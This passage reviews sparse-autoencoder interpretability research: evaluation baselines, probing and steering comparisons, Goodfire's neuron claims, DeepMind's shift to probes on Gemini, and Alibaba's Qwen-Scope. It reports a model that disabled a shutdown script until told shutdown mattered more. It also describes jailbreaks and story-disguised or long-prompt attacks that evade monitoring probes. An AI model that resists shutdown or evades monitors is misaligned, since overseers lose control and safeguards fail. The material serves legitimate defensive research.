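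A small rise in spliced loss can also correspond to a large loss of compute, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, and tracing circuits may require inserting SAEs at many layers. Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed, and proposed judging SAEs by explainability as well. But the automated scores that most researchers use to measure explainability have a problem too.

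### Good scores from random networks

If automated labelling measures what a model has learned, latents from an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They could use real untrained models because EleutherAI had published the Pythia weights from before training. They also replaced the weights of trained models with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

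They trained TopK SAEs on each version, sampled 100 latents per SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test the descriptions. Scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially in the largest model. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the first layer. Scores then fell to about chance.

The control suggests an explanation. Even in a random network, a given token always enters as the same vector, so an SAE can easily find a latent that fires on one word. A description such as "the word 'Tuesday'" is then accurate and scores well, although the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

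Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones with another measure, entropy, which shows how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if latents become more abstract, but not in the random models. SAEs therefore do find something in trained models that is absent from random ones, but the standard labelling score doesn't measure it.

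Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced randomness into the SAE instead of the language model. They began with artificial activations, as Sharkey and his co-authors had in 2022, but made the problem much harder by using 32 times as many true directions as dimensions, up from twice as many in the earlier test. The new data had 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its settings matched the data.

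When all the directions were equally common, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions (BatchTopK found 3). TopK, surprisingly, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

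This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right directions, but weaker evidence about how often SAEs fail on real models. Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic setting to be harder still, because real features are correlated. But their setting is also unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions. In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, the SAEs ranged from about one active latent for every seven dimensions to one for every 29.

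For those tests, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and its output direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

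The soft-frozen version performed nearly as well as the ordinary, fully trained SAE. With JumpReLU and 160 active latents, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE. With BatchTopK, its latents scored 0.88 on automated labelling, compared with 0.90. On RAVEL, it matched or beat the ordinary SAE.

However, "soft-frozen" directions are not very random. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach about 0.6 with almost any target (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which is about 30 times what chance would give. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore still learn a lot. The researchers had noticed that the loss of ordinary SAEs levels off early in training, with directions still near their starting values, and they instead suspect that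 small adjustments improve the reconstruction without changing what the latents mean.

The fully frozen versions are a fairer test of random directions, and they did clearly worse on some measures. The frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on RAVEL, where the ordinary SAE scored 0.72–0.74. But both scored 0.70 on one sparse probing test. With 73,728 random directions to choose from, some will match almost any labelled concept by chance. Sparse probing scores are therefore poor evidence of what an SAE has learned unless they are compared with a random baseline.

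Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how SAEs are currently evaluated, not as a verdict against SAEs. Their baselines also require little compute. They trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU with the open dictionary_learning library, and took several tests from SAEBench.

### Steering and detecting known concepts

An SAE could be useful even if its latents aren't the model's true features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench to compare SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model towards it. They took the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, which should have helped the SAEs because each concept already had a latent. They generated text with and without each concept and used it to test the methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

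For detection, the score is the probability that a text containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. SAE latents averaged about 0.70. Difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, scored about 0.94.

Much of this gap came from the latents' published labels. When the researchers instead used the labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the SAE's average rose to about 0.92. Good latents often existed but were hard to find from their labels. However, using examples this way removes one of the SAE's main advantages, because anyone with labelled examples can use difference-in-means without training an SAE.

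In AxBench's steering test, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that discusses the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets zero. Prompting averaged about 0.89 and SAE latents about 0.17. Difference-in-means also scored poorly, at about 0.24, so steering with a single direction is part of the problem.

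Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. The texts that activate a latent show what it detects, but not necessarily what it makes the model produce, and few latents do both well. When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold and became competitive with some methods trained on labels. This is good evidence that SAEs can steer, but tripling a score of 0.17 gives only about 0.5, so prompting is easier and better for a company that wants its model to mention a particular subject.

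Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for situations where SAEs should have an advantage over ordinary probes. An ordinary probe on Gemma 2 9B reads thousands of activation values, so it might learn the wrong pattern if it has few examples. A probe that reads only a few relevant SAE latents has less opportunity to do so. They therefore tested both kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

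The researchers asked whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who tries every available method on each task and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples. Counting the tasks on which an SAE probe wins would be misleading, because with enough methods a new one will occasionally win by luck. Adding SAE probes gave no consistent improvement in any of the four situations.

The researchers eventually used simple methods without SAEs to get similar results on the other tasks where SAEs had at first seemed better, such as finding mislabelled data and patterns that a classifier shouldn't rely on. This is the most convincing negative result on SAEs' usefulness, because the team tried hard to find a case that favoured SAEs and put equal effort into the alternatives. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing probing results around the same time.

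### Latents that seem to represent reasoning

Several research groups had looked for "reasoning" latents by comparing activations on worked solutions and other text. Worked solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that detects those words would pass the same test. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish latents that detect reasoning from latents that detect such words, using 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset.

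In each configuration, the researchers selected the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. They found the tokens and short phrases that activated each latent most strongly, then inserted a few into ordinary text, such as three single tokens or one three-token phrase. They measured the change in activation in units of the typical variation between texts, and counted a change of at least 0.8 as large. Between 45% and 90% of the latents fired after the insertion, depending on the configuration.

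The remaining latents went through a harder test. A language model guessed what each one responded to, then tried to activate it with text that contained no reasoning and to switch it off by paraphrasing real reasoning. The model succeeded at both, and no latent met all the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. In a small steering study, strengthening the candidates barely changed benchmark results. The developer of the layer 18 SAE for Qwen3.5-4B had already reached a similar conclusion, because steering with latents for "wait" and "however" made the model worse at mathematics.

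Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Even if an SAE's directions are perfect, its sparsity penalty can remove most of the reasoning from an activation while keeping the cue. Suppose an activation on reasoning text has 1 unit along a direction for "wait". The rest of the reasoning also has a total length of 1, but it varies randomly over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 in each. As in the earlier shrinkage examples, the penalty reduces every strength by λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the "wait" latent keeps 0.8 of its unit, but nearly all the others fall to zero. On average, only about 1% of the squared length of the varied part survives.

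The criteria are strict, and a latent that responds to reasoning but also to a stray "wait" may still be useful despite these false positives. Reasoning may also involve many latents together, with no single latent dedicated to it. But the study makes it hard to trust a claim that a latent represents an abstract concept when the only evidence is a comparison of two sets of texts.

### The case for discovery

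AxBench and the probing study both assume that the researcher already knows what to look for, which favours other methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on this basis in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If someone can describe a concept and collect examples of it, a probe or a prompt will usually do better. An SAE is useful when nobody has thought of the concept, because its training needs no labels.

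The best evidence that SAEs are useful comes from outside language model safety. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on embeddings of whole texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe them. The result is a set of hypotheses, which might include, for example, that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives, and it used a tenth to a hundredth of the compute of recent methods based on language models. Because researchers can test each hypothesis on new data, a latent can be useful even if it isn't a true feature of anything.

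OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent is an example closer to AI safety. The researchers started with a model that behaved badly and used an SAE to find a candidate cause without having to name it first. However, they did not compare the SAE with other ways of finding candidate causes.

The faults of SAEs also matter less for discovery than for monitoring. Absorption may make a latent miss some cases, but a researcher can still identify the concept from the cases it catches and then train a probe for it. Dependence on the random seed is more of a problem because one SAE may miss what another would have found, although training several reduces the risk. The main danger is misreading a latent, as the work on reasoning shows. This defence of SAEs is plausible, but it limits them to suggesting hypotheses that other methods then test.

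### Goodfire's argument for ordinary neurons

A more fundamental challenge is that SAEs may solve a problem that modern language models mostly don't have. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed uninterpretable. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and they used neurons directly to trace circuits.

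In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the earlier view at OpenAI, where an automated labelling project he started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata now treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", since the two can mean different things. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

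The essay also reinterprets earlier evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures of concepts in language models to neurons that gradually came to detect related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

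If this is right, SAEs lose much of their original purpose. Researchers could study neurons without training a second model, and would avoid reconstruction error and dependence on the SAE's random seed. SAEs might still be useful on the residual stream, where most labs have trained them, because the residual stream combines the outputs of many neurons and attention heads.

The essay acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job. Looking mainly at strong activations favours neurons, which is why Anthropic's 2023 ratings covered the full range of activations.

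*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from Goodfire, partly answers this objection. Its authors include Curt Tigges, who helped write SAELens, and Thomas McGrath, who worked on Goodfire's SAEs for Llama. The team tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the weak activations that are hardest to interpret also seem to matter least.

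Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to rule out, however, and latents from random transformers pass a similar test. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

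The essay quickly drew objections. In the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote AxBench, calls it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda calls the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These suggestions are sensible because safety researchers worry most about how models behave in unfamiliar situations.

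The most detailed objection concerns the number of neurons. In November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is about 4,600 in each of the 27B model's 62 layers, while Google recommends SAEs with 30 to 60 active latents. An SAE may lose more of the model's performance, but it gives a person far less to read. The post also reports that Goodfire's figure leaves out neurons in an always-on part of the model. With those included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The post does not test the 90% estimate.

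Other evidence supports part of Goodfire's argument. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

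According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that readable neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are not necessarily the best tool for a known task.

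## Google DeepMind's move away from SAE research

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025 it announced that it would give this research lower priority, partly because its own SAEs had done worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests. It still released a larger SAE suite that December. By January 2026 Google was running probes on Gemini, and none of the probes it reported testing used SAEs.

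### The harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task that people outside interpretability would care about and that might favour SAEs. They chose to detect whether a chatbot user is asking for something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even if it included a jailbreak that got the model to comply.

Like Kantamneni and colleagues, the researchers expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to learn fewer spurious correlations than a linear probe on the full activation, and so to generalize better to unfamiliar prompts.

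The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples came from HarmBench, which contains harmful requests, and Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. One test used more prompts of the same kinds. The "out-of-distribution" test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from the probes' training data.

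| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Much worse, even on the training examples | Worse, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the first row | About 0.048 below the first row |

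Each score is the probability that a harmful prompt ranks above a harmless one. SAE probes did worst where the team had expected an advantage. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The last row suggests part of the reason. The reconstruction leaves out information that hardly matters for familiar prompts but matters for new ones, so a test on familiar prompts would have missed the problem. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, which would be a basic problem for SAEs. Or the SAEs may have learned those concepts badly, which better training could fix. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

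SAEs did help the team clean its data. Only Alpaca contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probes. The results therefore understate what SAEs contributed, although Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar problems by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

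### What the team did and did not conclude

Smith and colleagues say this experiment alone would not have changed their plans, but they also relied on other groups' disappointing results on probing, steering and unlearning. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where SAEs beat simple methods. They decided to stop most work on improving SAEs for the time being, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

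The DeepMind researchers expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the main faults. They did not conclude that everyone should stop working on SAEs, and they admitted that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

One reader objected that the test started from a human concept, which favours probes. An SAE might instead find the model's own, slightly different concept of harm, which would better predict whether the model will refuse. This is a fair defence of SAEs for studying models, but it doesn't help a company that wants to block harmful requests, since the company has to apply its own definition of harm.

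Samuel Marks, who helped write the dictionary_learning library, defended a different use of SAEs. If a classifier guesses professions from biographies but relies partly on gender, someone who can recognise the gender latents can remove them without collecting examples that separate gender from profession. Marks thought solving this kind of problem was more important than discovering things nobody had anticipated, but conceded that deleting certain words also worked well in this case. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up often, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data instead.

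### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team extended its argument from SAEs to interpretability as a whole. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up its earlier aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and said it would instead work on specific problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.

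Researchers first choose a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they know they are being tested. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models, where success would be real evidence of progress. For this goal, they could take a current model that behaves differently in tests and try to suppress the difference. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but recommends checking after about two weeks whether it has produced anything that can pass an objective test.

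The team also recommends starting with the simplest method. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda described the team's investigation of a model that, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. A colleague read the model's chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, it stopped resisting. They ended the investigation without using an SAE or looking at any activations.

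SAEs are the team's main example of research that went wrong for lack of a proxy task. For much of 2024 it tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. Practical tests then led him to conclude, much as Peng, Movva and colleagues did, that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones.

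The team gave other reasons for the change. Models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted, so there was more to test. Reverse-engineering models still seemed far off, partly because the error in SAEs and related methods showed no sign of going away. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially valued results in the next two to five, in case AGI arrives soon.

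### Objections and replies

In a comment on the post, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that planning research around its expected impact discourages the most important discoveries. He gave the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work.

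The team had anticipated part of this objection. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it argues that researchers enjoy such work and already do too much of it, so the next researcher should probably choose something more practical. This argument depends on how many people are doing each kind of research, and Google DeepMind admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

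*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compared practical interpretability to making spectacles. Spectacles were enormously useful, but Galileo made his discoveries by pointing a telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest. After a reader pointed out that Galileo had long been thinking about the big astronomical questions of his time, Bau agreed and revised the post. The story therefore supports pursuing deep questions more than exploring at random, which narrows the disagreement with the Google team.

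The objection most relevant to SAEs is about how research gets selected. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that interpretability methods carry extra overhead but must compete on the same measures as methods that ignore a model's internals. The work that survives is then whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

Google DeepMind's post partly answers this concern by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. However, the post states in a footnote that the teams had access to a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some successful solutions were little more than a clever text search. Even a task designed to test understanding can reward a shortcut, as Yogesh fears. The team's advice to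 keep looking for such shortcuts is sensible, but it works only if someone notices them.

A simple method may also outperform others only because today's models are simple. One way to extract a secret from a model is to write the first few words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. A commenter expected this to work less well as models learn to detect it, and suggested training current models to do so and then testing other methods on them. The reply was that such artificial models are useful for testing one narrow prediction, but a real model with the problem provides better evidence when one is available.

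A few days later, Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's SAE paper, made the case for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement of personal views. Gao argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. Gao also argues that research toward full understanding can be tested objectively. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and measure how much worse the model performs.

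According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers must use weaker ones for now. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it doesn't address the Google team's complaint that in 2024 it had a metric to improve without knowing what the improvement was worth. The Alignment Research Center (ARC, 2026) has since set a more concrete challenge by releasing models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers still find hard to explain, and ambitious methods that fail on these are unlikely to explain a model as large as Gemini.

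### Why the team still released Gemma Scope 2

The larger suite came out in the same month as the post on pragmatic interpretability, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* links to the team's reasons for giving SAE research a lower priority. The release was consistent with that decision because the team had stopped trying to invent better SAEs but still thought existing designs were good for exploration.

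Gemma Scope 2 also used a finding from the negative-results project. While investigating why their SAEs had done badly, Smith and colleagues found that fine-tuning an existing SAE on chat data worked about as well as training a new one on it. The team later made the suite's chat SAEs this way.

They also tried a penalty on latents that are active too often, like the one later used in the suite. An ordinary sparsity penalty depends only on the average firing frequency, so two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens get the same penalty as one that fires on 19% and another that fires on 1%. If the penalty also includes the squares of these frequencies, the even pair adds 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the uneven pair adds about 0.036, so training discourages the very active latent.

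These SAEs were trained on Gemma but could still help with Gemini in one way. Smith and colleagues suggest using a small model's SAEs to look for flaws in a dataset, such as the question marks in Alpaca, before using the data with a larger model. This works because the flaws are in the data. They do not report doing this for Gemini.

### Probes on Gemini

The March experiment had shown that linear probes can work well, and Smith and colleagues expected companies to find many uses for them as monitors that need little compute. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported on using probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Kramár, Conmy, Shah and Nanda worked on both projects.

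A probe takes very little extra computation because Gemini already computes the activations while reading a prompt. The main difficulty is that prompts can be very long. The researchers tested harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a user's request came with entire codebases. Attackers could hide a harmful request in a prompt like this.

A standard linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

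score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ)/n

Here w is the learned direction, xⱼ is the activation at token j, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose the threshold is zero, a harmful request has ten tokens that score 9 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is 4, so the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.9, so the probe misses the request.

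Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, because the harmful tokens still score 9 however long the prompt is. But a harmless prompt with a million tokens has a million chances to produce one high score by accident. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. Their selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens, using weights that depend on the activations, and then takes the highest of these averages.

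| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
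| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, which still dilutes the signal from a short attack. Training it on long prompts lowered its error to 2.38% but took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe needed only short training examples.

The weighted error makes all these classifiers look safer than they are. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and false alarms annoy many users. That weighting is reasonable for a product, but a probe with a weighted error of 2.64% can still miss more than 40% of the attacks disguised as stories. None of the methods was reliable against attackers who adapt to the defence.

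Gemini 2.5 Flash had a somewhat lower error than the selected probe, but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. The best arrangement ran the probe first and sent only the uncertain cases to Flash. When about 8% of prompts were sent to Flash, the error was lower than for either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

Kramár and colleagues describe the deployment only in general terms. They say their findings informed the successful use of probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini, and they thank a separate Google team for its work on adding them. Their experiments covered users' inputs and did not test whether a probe could stop Gemini partway through a harmful answer.

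### Whether probes count as interpretability

This is routine use of a model's activations in a commercial product, which is more than Google has reported for SAEs. But it falls outside the team's definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. In its December post, Google DeepMind classifies probes against misuse as a use of "model internals" for another purpose. A probe can flag a prompt that resembles known attacks without explaining how Gemini processes it.

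The probes are still connected to interpretability research. The people who built them had learned to work with activations, and SAE research had given several of them a reason to test simple probes carefully. The same thing happened at Anthropic, which changed direction similarly in 2026. The moving-average probe in the table comes from earlier Anthropic work led by Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of the Pythia paper.

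## Alibaba's Qwen-Scope and the record of other developers

Alibaba's Qwen team proposed using SAEs to build better models while Google DeepMind was moving from SAEs to probes. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, a suite of SAEs for its open Qwen models, on 30 April 2026, according to GMT8 Press (2026). The accompanying paper, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), describes experiments in steering, evaluation, data preparation and training. Only the experiments on unwanted language mixing compare an SAE with other methods designed for the same problem, and the paper does not say that Alibaba trained any released Qwen model this way.

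### What Alibaba released

| Language model | Layers | Latents per SAE | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 28 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, base | 24 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 32 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, chat | 64 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | 48 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 (narrow) or 100 (wide) |
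| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | 40 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 (narrow) or 100 (wide) |

Each model has two groups of SAEs, with one SAE per layer in each group. That makes 14 groups, 544 SAEs and about 37 million latents, more than in the first Gemma Scope, though many probably overlap. The last two models are mixtures of experts, and their wider SAEs have 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, compared with 16 in all the other SAEs.

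The Qwen team used OpenAI's TopK rule and its auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents, with the same weight of 1/32. Almost all the SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents at the end of training. The team also discarded activation vectors of extreme length, which came mostly from the first token of a passage. The team's account of the training doesn't include reconstruction error or spliced loss, so users have to measure these themselves.

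Alibaba Cloud says in its announcement that the team trained the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data. Google DeepMind used at least eight times as many tokens for each Gemma Scope SAE. Alibaba's pretraining data is private, so nobody else can repeat the training exactly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces an alternative suite of SAEs, trained on public web text, for the chat versions of Qwen3. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, while this suite also covers attention and MLP outputs.

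Six of the seven Qwen-Scope models are base models, but most people use chat models. On the model card for one of the SAEs, Alibaba says that using base SAEs on later versions of a model is reasonable in most situations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a paper from outside Alibaba, applied the SAE for the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B to the chat version. On 549 test items, the reconstruction explained only about half the variance, but an intervention on the SAE's latents had the expected effect in all 30 cases tried. An earlier check gave a figure of 82% for the variance explained, but it used activations from the wrong layer.

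### The licence

Qwen-Scope's model card lists a custom "qwen" licence, whereas Gemma Scope has a permissive one. Alibaba licenses some of its language models less strictly. SemiAnalysis reports that the weights of Qwen3.5-397B are under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. In 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B under an older Qwen License Agreement, which ScanCode LicenseDB classes as proprietary but free. The terms for Qwen-Scope may differ from that agreement.

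The card also includes a warning that forbids using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except for scientific research. It also forbids generating harmful information that violates public order, good morals or "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission to use the SAEs, and Alibaba reserves the right to interpret the rules.

This could be a problem for safety researchers. A standard way to test whether a latent represents racist slurs is to strengthen it and see whether the model produces them. The exception for scientific research may cover this test, but the wording leaves unclear whether it applies to generating harmful text. A company building a product on Qwen-Scope would have even more reason to ask a lawyer first.

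### Steering away from unwanted Chinese

Qwen models sometimes insert Chinese into an answer that should be in English. The Qwen team ranked the latents by how active they were on one such answer and found a strongly active one for Chinese text, number 6159. When the team suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. In another example, strengthening a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a story written in modern Chinese.

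These are two chosen examples, without success rates or a comparison with simply asking for English. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, provides better evidence. They collected answers that had switched to Chinese and found that the Chinese latent became gradually more active over the tokens before the switch. Subtracting its direction just before the switch made Chinese less likely to appear, while subtracting an English latent's direction had little effect, so it is unlikely that any disturbance would have worked equally well. But the researchers already knew where each switch occurred, and a product would have to predict it.

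### Measuring redundancy between benchmarks

Developers run many benchmarks on every version of a model, and a smaller set would save money. The Qwen team treats the latents active on the last token of a question as a list of what the question tests. If many questions activate the same latents, the benchmark is redundant:

redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/F

N is the number of questions, F is the number of latents that the whole benchmark activates, and cₙ is the average share of those latents that n random questions activate. Suppose three questions all activate the same two latents. Every cₙ is then 1, and the redundancy is 3/2 = 1.5. If each question instead activates two latents that no other question activates, the shares are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the redundancy is 2/6, or about 0.33.

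To test the SAE measure of redundancy, the team also measured redundancy by how well random subsets of each benchmark preserved the ranking of 26 versions of pretrained models. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would mean they ordered the benchmarks identically. The result is useful because the SAE method doesn't require running all 26 models.

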